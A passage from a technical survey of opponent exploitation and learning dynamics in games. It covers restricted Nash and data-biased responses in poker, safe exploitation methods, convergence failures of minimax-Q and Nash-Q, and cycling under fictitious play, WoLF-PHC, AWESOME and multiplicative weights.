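For every p between 2/3 and 8/9, the restricted Nash response is to play rock with probability 1/3 and paper with probability 2/3. Below that range the agent plays the equilibrium, and above it the agent always plays paper. In a game this small, the strategy changes at only two values of p. Poker has so many situations that the strategy appears to change gradually.

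Johanson and colleagues prove that every restricted Nash response is also an ε-safe best response to the model, where ε is the response's own exploitability. This means that no strategy with the same limit on loss does better against the model. When the opponent is free, it plays whatever hurts the agent most, so an agent using the restricted Nash response earns the game value minus ε. Any other ε-safe strategy would earn at least that much against a free opponent. If it also earned more against the model, it would earn more overall, and the agent's strategy would not be an equilibrium strategy of the modified game.

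The method needs no special solver. The modified game is ordinary poker with a hidden chance event at the start of each hand, and Johanson and colleagues computed each response in less than a day on one processor. They chose p separately for each of the seven programs they had modelled, so that every response was exploitable for about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand in their simplified version of Texas hold'em. Then they reran the tournament in which five of the seven plain best responses had lost money on average:

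| Target program | Restricted response's winnings from the target | Restricted response's average against all eight |
|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 85 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 234 | 57 |
| A60 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 293 | 46 |
| S1239 | 111 | 59 |
| S1399 | 112 | 58 |
| S2298 | 31 | 54 |

All seven responses now won on average. The restriction reduced winnings most against the weakest program, A60, which lost 2,170 to its plain best response and 582 to the restricted one. It barely reduced winnings against S1239, S1399 and S2298, three similar programs that play close to equilibrium. The response to S1399 won 105 against S1239, only 6 less than the response designed for S1239.

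The near-equilibrium program averaged 56 without trying to exploit any opponent. Three of the seven restricted responses did worse than that, and only the response to A60 did much better. A restricted response is useful mainly to an agent that has some idea which opponent it faces.

An agent can learn during a match which counter-strategy works against its opponent. Johanson and colleagues gave a program four counter-strategies and an algorithm that favours whichever has earned the most so far, and ran matches of 1,000 hands. The program made all its profit from one very weak opponent when its counter-strategies were plain best responses. When they were restricted responses, it lost to none of the four opponents it had prepared for. It also won more from two competition entries it had never seen than the near-equilibrium program did, while the plain best responses did badly against both.

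### Trusting the model only where there is data

A single p applies the same trust to the whole model, although an agent usually has thousands of observations of common situations and none of rare ones. Johanson and Bowling showed the harm this can do with Orange, the aggressive program whose games against itself were useless for modelling it. Its designers had solved a version of poker that paid the winner 7% extra, so it bet too much, but no opponent could win more than 28 thousandths of a bet per game from it in the simplified game. Because Orange's flaws were so small, errors in the model mattered. As p rose, the restricted responses kept winning more from the model of Orange, but past a certain point they won less from Orange itself.

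Their remedy, the data-biased response, sets a separate probability for each situation the opponent can face. If the agent has never seen the opponent act there, the probability is 0 and the opponent in the modified game is free, so the agent prepares for the worst. The probability then rises with the number of observations n, up to a maximum that the agent chooses. One version, with the maximum at 1, is

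probability of following the model = n / (s + n)

where s is a constant. With s = 1, one observation gives 0.5 and ten give 0.91. This formula has a Bayesian justification. The agent doesn't commit to one prior belief about the opponent but considers every Dirichlet prior worth at most s imaginary observations, and plays the strategy whose result is best under the least favourable of them.

Data-biased responses did not overfit Orange as long as trust in the opponent model grew with the data, even when the maximum trust was set to 1. A version that trusted the model fully after a single observation did overfit. With only 100 or 1,000 games of data, the agent gained very little but also became only marginally more exploitable. Orange's games against itself also became usable, because the agent no longer had to make up a default for situations they didn't cover.

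### Risking only what the opponent has given away

An agent that keeps ε fixed can lose ε in every round, for as long as the game lasts. McCracken and Bowling therefore let ε change with the agent's results. After each round, their Safe Policy Selection algorithm updates it as follows:

ε ← ε + f(t + 1) + (average payoff of the agent's mixture against the opponent's actual action) − (game value)

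The limit rises after a good round and falls after a bad one. The term f is a small allowance that shrinks over time, such as 1/t in rock-paper-scissors. In the worst case, the agent's total expected loss is the sum of these allowances, which for 1/t is about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds, and its average loss per round goes to zero.

They tested this on 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition, all of which tried to model their opponents. Each program in turn supplied recommendations, and Safe Policy Selection determined how far to follow them. Fifteen programs scored significantly higher with this protection and none significantly lower. RussRocker4's loss to Iocaine Powder, the strongest entrant, shrank from 519 points over 1,000 rounds to 14, while its 992-point win over the weakest entrant did not change. It rose from 11th place to 4th. Iocaine Powder gained nothing, since it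 rarely lost.

Safe Policy Selection can still finish a match slightly below the game value. In 2011 Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm conjectured that an agent could not exploit its opponent without some expected loss, but their later paper, *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015), disproved this. The method, which Jeary and Turrini (2023) describe in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, depends on gifts. An opponent's strategy is a gift if the agent has an equilibrium strategy to which it is not a best response. By playing that equilibrium strategy against the gift, the agent expects to earn more than the game value without taking any risk.

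Suppose the players repeatedly play the example state with two moves and three replies as a matrix game. The equilibrium strategy plays the first move 53% of the time and averages 292 against replies 2 and 3 but 346 against reply 1, so the opponent makes a gift of 54 points on average each time it uses reply 1. The agent keeps an account k, which starts at 0, and after every round adds its average payoff minus the game value. It then plays only strategies whose exploitability is at most k.

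With 54 points in the account, the agent can play the first move 71% of the time instead of 53%. If the opponent answers with reply 2, the agent averages 238, the account returns to 0, and the agent goes back to the equilibrium. If the opponent uses reply 1 again, the account grows by 112. The account can never go below zero, because the agent never plays a strategy that could lose more than the account holds. The account is the agent's total expected winnings above the game value, so the agent never falls behind what equilibrium play guarantees.

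The account has to ignore luck in the agent's own random choices. Suppose an agent in rock-paper-scissors staked any point it actually won. It would play each move a third of the time in the first round and, if it won, always play paper in the second. An opponent that knows this would then play scissors and take the point back. If the agent loses the first round, it has nothing to stake and, on average, does not recover the loss. Over the two rounds it loses a third of a point on average. In poker, where a hand reveals only part of the opponent's strategy, the agent assumes that the opponent would have replied perfectly in every situation that did not come up, and counts only the mistakes it can prove.

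Not every game allows this. In rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies, every action earns the same against the equilibrium strategy, so no opponent strategy is a gift, and the account stays at 0 even against an opponent that always plays rock.

Ganzfried and Sandholm proposed three ways to spend the account. One stakes all of it in every round. Another plays the equilibrium until the account covers the full exploitability of a best response, then plays that. The last saves the account for the end of the match. Jeary and Turrini tested close variants of all three in Kuhn poker, a tiny game in which each player gets one card and can bet once, here with six cards. They took over four types of opponent from the 2015 paper and played 1,000 hands against each, 40,000 times over. These are the agent's average winnings per hand, in pounds, with an ante of £1:

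| Agent's method | Random opponent | Opponent close to equilibrium | Random for 100 hands, then a best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | 0.141 | −0.038 | −0.041 |
| Stake the whole account | 0.270 | −0.036 | −0.035 |
| Wait, then best-respond | 0.202 | −0.037 | −0.040 |
| Save for the end | 0.172 | −0.037 | −0.042 |

The game value for the agent is −0.061, because it acts first. Every method earned that amount, to within sampling error, against an equilibrium opponent. Staking the whole account nearly doubled the winnings against the random opponent, and it did slightly better than equilibrium play even against the opponent that turned into a best responder. Saving for the end was a mistake against that opponent, because the agent's model of it was out of date by the time the agent began to exploit it. Against the opponent close to equilibrium, the gains were at best about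 £2 in 1,000 hands, since such an opponent is hard to exploit.

### When the agent's own strategy is only approximate

This method needs an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has for the largest poker games. Jeary and Turrini replace the game value with the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting strategy, a standard they call prime-safety. The agent's expected payoff then never falls below that worst case.

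An opponent's failure to exploit the agent's own flaws now counts as a gift and adds to the account, so a flawed agent builds up credit faster than a perfect one. In the six-card game, an agent whose strategy came from a three-card version of the game earned only 0.036 against the random opponent. When it staked its account, it earned 0.481, well above the 0.270 of the agent with a near-exact equilibrium strategy. But the extra credit also let it take more risk. Its guarantee was only −0.098, and it did worse than the near-exact agent against the opponent that switched to a best response (−0.047 compared with −0.035).

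Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, object to the usual standard for a similar reason. They consider it too strict to require an exploiting agent to guarantee at least the game value, because large games are so complex that even a cautious strategy is exploitable.

### Checking each strategy before playing it

Li and Huang, in July 2026, put the safety check at a different point. In a restricted response the limit on loss follows from the way the agent builds the strategy. Their method, confidence-scheduled restricted responses, builds a candidate however it can and then measures how much that exact strategy could lose. In Leduc hold'em it works like this:

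1. The agent starts with the equilibrium strategy and counts the opponent's actions in 12 groups of similar situations, such as holding a king and facing a raise.
2. At hands 40, 80, 160, 320, 480 and 640 it computes a confidence interval for each action's frequency. It flags an action only if the whole interval lies more than 0.10 away from the equilibrium frequency. The intervals allow for repeated checking, so under idealised sampling assumptions the chance of any false flag in the match is at most 5%.
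3. It builds a model that departs from equilibrium only at the flagged actions, and by the smallest amount the interval allows.
4. It solves for a restricted response at some p from a fixed list between 0 and 0.9.
5. It computes the opponent's best response to this candidate in the full game. The opponent's gain above the game value is the candidate's certificate. If the certificate is within the budget, here 0.15 chips per hand, the agent plays the candidate, and it may try up to two higher values of p at one checkpoint. If not, it tries a lower p.

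The certificate doesn't depend on the opponent model, so a bad model can reduce the agent's profit but can't raise its expected loss on a hand above the budget, even if the opponent knows the agent's strategy.

Against the 24 flawed Leduc opponents, the method won 0.209 chips per hand more than equilibrium play in the last fifth of an 800-hand match. A rival method that exploited a weakness only after its winnings had proved the weakness existed gained 0.034. Choosing by coin toss between the equilibrium and a best response to the same model gained 0.227, but this strategy was exploitable for up to 2.04, nearly 14 times the budget. The new method's worst certificate was 0.1496. The schedule added less than the certificate did, since a restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 gained 0.193 and happened to stay within the budget. With p fixed at 0.7, it exceeded the budget by 65% in a smaller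 test.

The safe method won less than a fifth of the 1.169 that a perfectly informed best response would have won, and it made a reliable profit from only 13 of the 24 opponents. It had difficulty exploiting opponents whose errors were small and spread over many situations. Of 12 such opponents, it began exploiting 1 within 800 hands, 5 within 2,400 and 7 within 5,000, using intervals suited to long matches.

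Results in two other games support the same conclusion. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice, the method won 0.181 per hand with a budget of 0.05. In a larger version of Leduc with five card ranks, it won 0.008. For the larger game, Li and Huang also built twelve opponents that play the equilibrium strategy except for one or more isolated blunders, and tested the three that passed a screening they had fixed in advance. A best response would win at least 1.30 chips a hand from each, but the method won nothing from them in 800 hands because the situation in which they blundered came up too rarely to confirm the mistake.

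The certificate takes 3 milliseconds to compute in Leduc, compared with 6.6 seconds for the restricted response it checks. But it requires an exact best response over the whole game, which is infeasible to compute in full-size Texas hold'em. Li and Huang leave approximate certificates to later work.

### Limits on loss outside zero-sum games

A restricted response assumes that an opponent free to choose its strategy will try to minimise the agent's payoff, which is the same as maximising its own only in a zero-sum game. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) instead defines an equilibrium in which a single opponent minimises the agent's payoff with probability ε and plays a best response with probability 1 − ε, while the agent best-responds to this mixture. In a zero-sum game the opponent's two behaviours coincide, so the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

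He illustrates this with chicken, in which two drivers head for a single-lane bridge. Both get 0 if both swerve and −10 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. In the mixed equilibrium each driver swerves 90% of the time, and doing so remains a safe equilibrium strategy for the agent up to ε = 0.1. Above that, the opponent goes straight more than 10% of the time out of spite alone, so the agent should always swerve. In a game about guarding three targets, the best strategy for a middle range of ε differs from both the equilibrium strategy and the most cautious one.

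Ganzfried proves that a safe equilibrium always exists, though finding one is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. If the agent has a model of the opponent, it can use that model in place of the spiteful behaviour that a safe equilibrium assumes. This extends restricted Nash response to games that have more than two players or are not zero-sum.

### An opponent that feigns weakness

An opponent can play badly on purpose, wait for the agent to respond, and then punish the response. PHC-Exploiter's losing stretch is an example. Whether this works depends on how much the opponent loses while playing badly and how much it can win back.

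In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent that pretends to favor rock can make up for four rounds of bait with one round of scissors if the agent always plays paper. If the agent instead plays the restricted response, rock a third of the time and paper two thirds, the opponent loses 1/6 per round of bait and wins 1/3 per round of scissors, so one round of scissors makes up for only two rounds of bait. The trick still works if the agent never revises its strategy, because a fixed restricted response caps the loss per round but not the total. Johanson and colleagues calculated their cap for a simplified version of poker, and the cap in the full game may be different.

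Data-biased responses protect the agent against thin data, but a deceptive opponent can supply as much data as it likes. With s = 1 and a maximum of 1, 99 observations of a feigned habit give that habit a weight of 0.99, so the agent plays almost a pure best response to a habit the opponent is about to drop. The method in *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* keeps the agent above the minimax payoff with high probability, provided that a set of candidate strategies contains the opponent's real one, but a sudden switch can take the opponent outside that set.

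Li and Huang built a feigning opponent that won 1.25 chips per hand from an exploiter with no limit on its risk, but only 0.009 from the agent with a budget. Against an opponent that computed a new best response every time the agent changed its strategy, the agent's largest expected loss on any hand was 0.063, equal to the certificate of the strategy in use. Without the budget, the average loss was 1.79.

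The methods limit different things:

| Method | Most a deceptive opponent can win, on average |
|---|---|
| Best response to a model | The largest loss in the game, every round until the agent reacts |
| Restricted response with fixed p | The response's exploitability, every round |
| Data-biased response | The response's exploitability, which can grow as the feigned data accumulates |
| Confidence-scheduled restricted response | The budget, every round |
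| Safe Policy Selection | The sum of the allowances over the whole match |
| Staking only gifts | Nothing over the whole match |

The gift method protects the agent from an opponent that feigns weakness and then punishes attempts to exploit it, because the opponent can win back only what it has already lost through real mistakes. The agent ignores habits that lose nothing against an equilibrium player, such as favoring rock in rock-paper-scissors, so an opponent can't gain by faking them. But this also means the agent can't exploit a player who really does favor rock.

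A per-hand budget allows that kind of exploitation, but the possible loss grows with each hand. With a budget of 0.15 chips per hand, an opponent that kept the agent at its limit throughout an 800-hand match would win 120 chips more than the game value. To do so, the opponent would first have to fake enough weakness to raise the agent's p, then keep the agent convinced while taking its chips. In a game small enough for exact certificates, the agent could also keep each certificate within the gifts it has accumulated. That would reduce the expected loss over the whole match to zero, but the agent could not exploit anything until its opponent's first costly mistake.

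## When learning does not settle: broken conditions and cycling play

The methods that cap an agent's loss start from an equilibrium strategy or something close to one, but an agent that has to learn the game by playing it may never learn such a strategy. Minimax-Q has a convergence theorem, but real games can violate its conditions in several ways, with different consequences. Learners that best-respond have a more basic problem, because some games have no fixed action they could settle on.

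### Replies that the opponent never uses

Minimax-Q converges only if the players keep trying every pair of actions in every state, and nothing obliges the opponent to cooperate. Suppose that in the example state with two moves and three replies, the opponent has never used reply 2. Uther and Veloso start every entry at zero, so the agent's table looks like this:

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 (never used) | Reply 3 |
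|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 500 | 0 | 375 |
| Second move | 175 | 0 | 200 |

Every mixture earns 0 against reply 2, so the agent values the state at 0, although it is worth 292. If another route leads to a state it values at 10, the agent takes that route and rarely comes back to discover the mistake.

Uther and Veloso's repair fills an untried entry with the lowest value seen for the same move. Here it errs in the opposite direction. The blank entries become 375 and 175, so the first move looks better against every reply. The agent therefore always plays it and values the state at 375. When the opponent eventually uses reply 2, the agent earns 150.

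An opponent can also withhold a reply until the agent has almost stopped learning. Littman's schedule lowers the learning rate to 0.01 after a million steps. At that rate, the agent must see the reply 69 times with the same move to correct half the error in one Q-table entry. Uther and Veloso point out that minimax-Q learns better against a random opponent than against an optimal one that never makes some moves.

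### A learning rate that never shrinks

With a constant learning rate, the newest sample always carries the same weight, so an entry keeps fluctuating around its true value. If the samples are independent, the variance of the entry settles at α/(2 − α) times the variance of one sample. At α = 0.1 this factor is 1/19, so the entry is no more reliable than a plain average of 19 samples, however long the agent plays. For the same reason, Lee's bound has a term that never shrinks.

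In the up-down game, suppose single samples have a standard deviation of 1, so an estimated entry is typically off by 0.23. If the agent estimates the up-left entry as 2.23 instead of 2, it plays up 38% of the time instead of 40%, and its guarantee drops from 0.2 to about 0.15. A smaller learning rate reduces this modest loss.

Uther and Veloso kept the learning rate constant so that their agents could keep up with opponents that were also learning, even though this meant losing the convergence guarantee. This makes sense for ordinary Q-learning, but Minimax-Q benefits less because its correct values don't depend on how the opponent plays.

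### Estimates that grow without bound

Large games have too many states to list their estimates in a table. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula, such as a neural network, that computes every estimate from the same adjustable weights. Changing a weight to correct the estimate for one state therefore changes the estimates for other states too.

Two states are enough to show the danger. van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, use an example by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy in which the formula has one weight w. It estimates the first state at w and the second at 2w. The first state leads to the second, and every reward is 0, so the correct weight is 0. An update at the first state moves its estimate towards γ times the estimate of the second:

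w ← w + α · (γ · 2w − w) = w · [1 + α · (2γ − 1)]

If γ is above 1/2, the bracket is greater than 1 and w moves away from 0 at every update. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, w grows by 8% each time, so a starting weight of 1 reaches about 2,200 after 100 updates. Each update raises the first estimate toward the second, but it also raises the second by twice as much.

Updates at the second state instead shrink w toward zero. If that state leads back to itself, as in the version in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), each update there changes w by −4α(1 − γ)w. To shrink w overall, the agent then needs more than two of these updates for every update at the first state when γ = 0.9, and about 25 when γ = 0.99. An agent that updates states as often as it visits them meets this condition, since it spends nearly all its time in the second state. If the updates follow some other distribution,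 w can grow.

This one-player problem is also a zero-sum Markov game in which the opponent has only one action, so minimax-Q fails on it in the same way. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the combination behind such failures the deadly triad: function approximation, updating estimates from other estimates, and training on data that don't come from the policy being valued. Minimax-Q has all three once a network replaces its table. The third applies because its values describe minimax play by both sides, while its data come from an exploring agent and an opponent that may play differently.

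To see how often divergence happens with real networks, Van Hasselt and colleagues trained 336 variants of the deep Q-network on each of 57 Atari games, with three runs apiece. No true value could exceed 100 in their set-up, so any larger estimate was wrong. Under the plain Q-learning update, 61% of runs produced such estimates, sometimes above a million, but none grew without bound and most came back down to plausible values. Computing the targets from a separate, slowly updated copy of the network helped a great deal, although in the two-state example a copy only delays the divergence. The results are encouraging for minimax-Q but are no guarantee, because these are single-player games.

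Lagoudakis and Parr (2002), in *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, give bounds for whatever estimates the agent ends up with. Let ε be the largest change that one more sweep over all the states would make to any entry. A sweep multiplies the distance from the true values by γ or less, so that distance is at most ε plus γ times itself. This means that:

- every entry is within ε / (1 − γ) of its true value;
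- the minimax strategy computed from the entries guarantees values within 2ε / (1 − γ) of the best possible.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, these limits are 1 and 2. In a game where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a limit of 2 excludes nothing. Lagoudakis and Parr also concede that nobody can compute ε in a large game, and that minimax-Q with function approximation has essentially no guarantee of stability or performance.

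They identify some safe cases. One is a formula that only averages stored values, because averaging can't magnify differences between estimates. Another is a game in which players can only continue or opt out, like two business partners with buy-out options. *Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game* notes that a minimax network proposed by Zhu and Zhao in 2020 has a convergence guarantee only for the version that uses a table.

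### Nash-Q outside zero-sum games

Junling Hu and Michael Wellman extended minimax-Q to games that are not zero-sum. In their algorithm, Nash-Q, the agent keeps a table for each player and values a state by its own payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the game those tables define.

Minimax-Q's convergence depends on small changes in the table causing only small changes in the value, and Nash equilibrium payoffs don't have this property. In Powers and Shoham's small game, the opponent prefers left when the agent plays down and right when the agent plays up. In a version with the agent's payoffs changed, down earns the agent 2 against left and 4 against right, while up earns 1.99 and 3.99. Down is always better, so the opponent replies with left and the agent gets 2. If both of up's payoffs rise by 0.02, up becomes better, the opponent replies with right, and the agent gets 4.01. A change of 0.02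 in the table has changed the value by 2.01, so errors can grow from one update to the next.

Nash-Q's convergence theorem therefore has a strong condition. Throughout learning, the tables for every state must define a game with a suitable equilibrium, and the agents must use that equilibrium in their updates. The equilibrium must either give every player its highest payoff in the whole table or be a saddle point, in which each player would benefit if someone else deviated. Games of pure common interest have the first kind, and zero-sum games have the second. Most other games are not guaranteed to have either, and even if a game meets the condition, the tables may not meet it while the agents are still learning. In 2000, Michael Bowling showed that the original proof was incomplete, gave a counterexample, and found stronger assumptions under which the proof works.

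### Why best-responders keep moving

Learners that best-respond can keep changing even when no condition is broken. If two best-responders each settle on a single action, those actions must form a Nash equilibrium. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in single actions, because whichever sides the pennies show, the player who lost would do better to switch. So in this game, two learners that always choose the action with the highest estimated payoff can't both stop changing.

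The mixed equilibrium doesn't keep the agents from changing their play either. Against an opponent that mixes evenly, heads and tails have the same expected payoff, so an agent that compares their values has no reason to mix evenly itself.

Here are the first ten rounds of matching pennies when both players use fictitious play. The agent wins when the pennies differ and the opponent wins when they match. Both players choose heads when the counts are tied.

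| Round | Agent | Opponent | Agent's payoff | Agent's heads–tails so far | Opponent's heads–tails so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | −1 | 1–0 | 1–0 |
| 2 | Tails | Heads | +1 | 1–1 | 2–0 |
| 3 | Tails | Heads | +1 | 1–2 | 3–0 |
| 4 | Tails | Tails | −1 | 1–3 | 3–1 |
| 5 | Tails | Tails | −1 | 1–4 | 3–2 |
| 6 | Tails | Tails | −1 | 1–5 | 3–3 |
| 7 | Heads | Tails | +1 | 2–5 | 3–4 |
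| 8 | Heads | Tails | +1 | 3–5 | 3–5 |
| 9 | Heads | Tails | +1 | 4–5 | 3–6 |
| 10 | Heads | Tails | +1 | 5–5 | 3–7 |

The players repeat one pair of actions for 1 round, the next pair for 2, the next for 3, and so on, so play becomes more and more predictable. But the total number of rounds grows much faster than the length of a run. After 100 runs, the players have played 5,050 rounds, and the latest run makes up only 2% of them. The agent has played heads exactly half the time and the opponent 49% of the time.

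In 1951 Julia Robinson proved that when two players use fictitious play in a zero-sum game with finitely many actions, the frequencies of their actions converge to equilibrium. This holds even if the actions themselves never settle.

### How slowly the frequencies converge

The usual measure of progress is the duality gap, the sum of the two players' exploitabilities. When fictitious play is run on matching pennies, the gap is about 0.02 after 5,050 rounds and 0.01 after 20,100. It shrinks like 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play is at least this fast in every zero-sum game. Robinson's proof guarantees only a far slower rate, under which halving the gap could take 262,144 times as many rounds when each player has ten actions.

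Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan refuted a strong form of Karlin's conjecture in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014). In their game, the row player scores a point when both players choose the same one of n actions. The gap shrinks only like t^(−1/n), but this slow rate requires an adversary to decide every tie between equally good actions. Jacob Abernethy, Kevin Lai and Andre Wibisono proved in 2021 that fictitious play with a fixed rule for ties achieves Karlin's rate in the same game.

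That left the natural form of the conjecture, without an adversary, which Wang (2025) disproved in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*. His game has ten actions per player and no ties after the first round. Both players always choose the same action, so the duality gap is twice the highest cumulative score of any action, divided by t. In rock-paper-scissors this score grows like √t. Wang links three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that play spends a long stretch in each copy before moving to the next, and each copy undoes progress made in the others. The kth stretch lasts about k² rounds, so k stretches take about k³ rounds. By then the highest score is about k², so the gap is about k²/k³ = 1/k, or t^(−1/3), and halving it takes eight times as many rounds.

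Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, went much further in November 2026. For every whole number k from 2 up, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks like t^(−1/k). No single rate t^(−γ) with γ > 0 therefore holds for fictitious play in all zero-sum games. They start from rock-paper-scissors and repeatedly enlarge the game, each time adding actions that reset the scores so that play can go through another long stretch of the smaller game. The rate is t^(−1/4) with 20 actions and t^(−1/8) with 76, where halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds. The proof assistant Lean has checked the construction.

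Karlin's rate holds in some families of games, including generalised versions of rock-paper-scissors when both players start and break ties in the same way. Nobody has characterised all the games in which it holds. The slowness comes from playing in discrete rounds. In an idealised continuous-time version, the gap shrinks like 1/t, as Christopher Harris showed in 1998 and *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) recounts.

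### Shapley's cycle

Outside zero-sum games, even the frequencies can fail to settle. Lloyd Shapley gave the standard example in 1964. Each cell lists the agent's payoff and then the opponent's:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Opponent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Agent plays B | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Agent plays C | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the agent starts with A and the opponent with B. The opponent's best response to A is C, the agent's best response to C is B, and so on through all six off-diagonal cells. If the players keep their current action in a tie, the first six runs last 1, 3, 9, 24, 63 and 162 rounds. Each run is roughly two and a half times as long as the one before, so the latest run makes up about 60% of all play and the frequencies never stop swinging back and forth.

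Together, these players earn more when they fail to converge. In equilibrium, each plays its three actions equally often and earns an average of 1 point a round, for a total of 2. On the cycle, they never both get 0, and their payoffs total 3 every round.

### PHC, WoLF-PHC and AWESOME

In matching pennies, policy hill-climbing circles the mixed equilibrium instead of settling on it, although it adjusts a mixed strategy and so could in principle reach one. As in the LOLA calculation, let u be the agent's lean towards heads and v the opponent's. If both players know the payoffs accurately, the agent shifts at a constant speed away from the side the opponent favours, and the opponent shifts at the same speed towards the side the agent favours. The sum |u| + |v| then never changes, so the strategies keep cycling around the equilibrium.

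*Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate* (Bowling and Veloso, 2002) proposed a remedy called WoLF, for "win or learn fast". A WoLF learner takes small steps while winning and larger ones while losing. The WoLF-PHC algorithm does not require the equilibrium to be known. It treats the learner as winning when its current strategy has a higher estimated value than the average of its past strategies.

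It works in the idealised game because the players' leans shrink as they cycle. Suppose the agent leans towards heads by 0.4 and the opponent is evenly mixed but starting to lean towards heads. The agent is losing, so it moves fast, and the opponent is winning, so it moves slowly. If the losing speed is twice the winning speed, the opponent's lean has reached only 0.2 by the time the agent is back to an even mixture. The roles then switch, so the lean halves every quarter-turn and falls to a sixteenth of its original size in a full circle.

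In Bowling and Veloso's experiments in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, over a million steps, PHC kept oscillating around the equilibrium and WoLF-PHC spiralled in towards it. Their convergence theorem covers only WoLF-IGA, a simplified relative that uses exact gradients. According to *AWESOME* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2007), the theorem assumes two players with at most two actions each, an opponent whose mixed strategy the learner can see, and infinitely small steps. WoLF-PHC sees only its own rewards and takes finite steps. Although it spiralled in towards equilibrium against a copy of itself, it lost steadily to PHC-Exploiter.

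Conitzer and Sandholm's own algorithm drops all four assumptions. AWESOME stands for "Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium", and it works in long blocks of rounds called epochs:

1. It computes an equilibrium before play begins and plays its part of it.
2. After each epoch, it compares how often each player, itself included, chose each action with the equilibrium probabilities. If they are close, it carries on.
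3. If they aren't, it picks an action at random and plays that. After each later epoch, it switches only if another action would have done significantly better.
4. If the players' frequencies differ too much between one epoch and the next, it concludes that someone is adapting, forgets everything and starts again.

Even a player that uses fixed probabilities will sometimes produce odd-looking frequencies by luck. In an epoch of 1,000 rounds, the chance that a given action's frequency is off by 0.1 or more is at most 2.5%, by Chebyshev's inequality. If every epoch carried a fixed chance of a false alarm, however small, AWESOME would certainly keep restarting. It therefore makes the epochs longer and the comparison stricter over time, at rates that shrink the chance of a false alarm fast enough to prevent this. If that chance started at 2.5% and halved each epoch, the chance of any false alarm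 would stay below 5%.

The AWESOME algorithm converges to a best response against opponents that eventually stop changing their strategies, and to a Nash equilibrium against copies of itself, for any number of players and actions. These guarantees require a game with only one state, known payoffs, and an equilibrium that the algorithm can compute. All copies must also compute the same equilibrium. The guarantees don't cover an opponent that keeps adapting in some other way.

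### Multiplicative weights: the average converges while play drifts away

Another family of learners aims for low external regret, the gap between what the agent earned and what its best single fixed action would have earned against the same opponent moves. The best-known member is multiplicative weights. After each round, the agent multiplies the probability of each action by e^(η × that action's payoff), where η is a small step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With a well-chosen η, its regret over T rounds grows no faster than about √T.

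Low regret makes the average strategies converge in a zero-sum game. Over T rounds, the agent's best fixed action would have earned T times what a best response earns against the opponent's average strategy, and the same holds for the opponent. When the two players' regrets are added, their actual earnings cancel because one player's gain is the other's loss, which leaves T times the duality gap of the two average strategies. So the gap equals the total regret divided by T. With multiplicative weights, the gap shrinks like 1/√T. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) extends the relation between regret and the gap to networks of zero-sum games.

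Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that if the equilibrium uses every action, the players' round-to-round strategies move away from it and towards the edge of the strategy space, where some actions have probabilities close to 0.

In matching pennies, let u and v be how far the agent and the opponent lean toward heads. The agent moves in the direction −v and the opponent in the direction u. The combined step (−v, u) is at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to their current position (u, v), so it takes them slightly farther from the equilibrium, just as a step at right angles to a circle's radius ends outside the circle. Under multiplicative weights the curves are not exactly circles, but the distance from equilibrium still grows when measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the agent starts at 60% heads, the opponent starts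 evenly mixed and η is 0.1, the players complete a full turn after about 63 rounds, by which time the agent is at about 63%, and later turns take it farther out. Over whole turns, the leans to each side nearly cancel, so average play stays close to the equilibrium even as actual play moves away from it.

Bailey and Piliouras find that a smaller step size slows the drift, but even a steadily shrinking one doesn't reverse it. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) shows that in almost all zero-sum games the strategies don't stay within a reasonable range of the equilibrium, though its theorem doesn't cover ordinary rock-paper-scissors. These results assume that each player sees the other's exact probabilities, but *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that the strategies still move to the edge of the strategy space when the players see only sampled actions.

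A learner can fail to settle even against an opponent that never leaves equilibrium. Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No-Regret Learning*, proved this for games with two actions each whose only equilibrium is fully mixed. The result holds for every learner that has the best possible regret rate and reacts only to the opponent's average play so far. Suppose an agent that wins by mismatching has played a million rounds of matching pennies against a fair coin, and its learning rate η is 1/√t, or 0.001. Chance alone typically leaves the number of tails about 1,000 ahead of or behind the number of heads. If tails is ahead by 1,000, it has come up 50.05% of the time, and heads would have earned the agent 2,000 more points than tails. Since 2,000 × 0.001 = 2, the agent favours heads by e² to 1 and plays it 88% of the time. Such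 swings never stop, because low regret requires the agent to respond to a bias this small, which could be real.

### Getting the current strategy to converge

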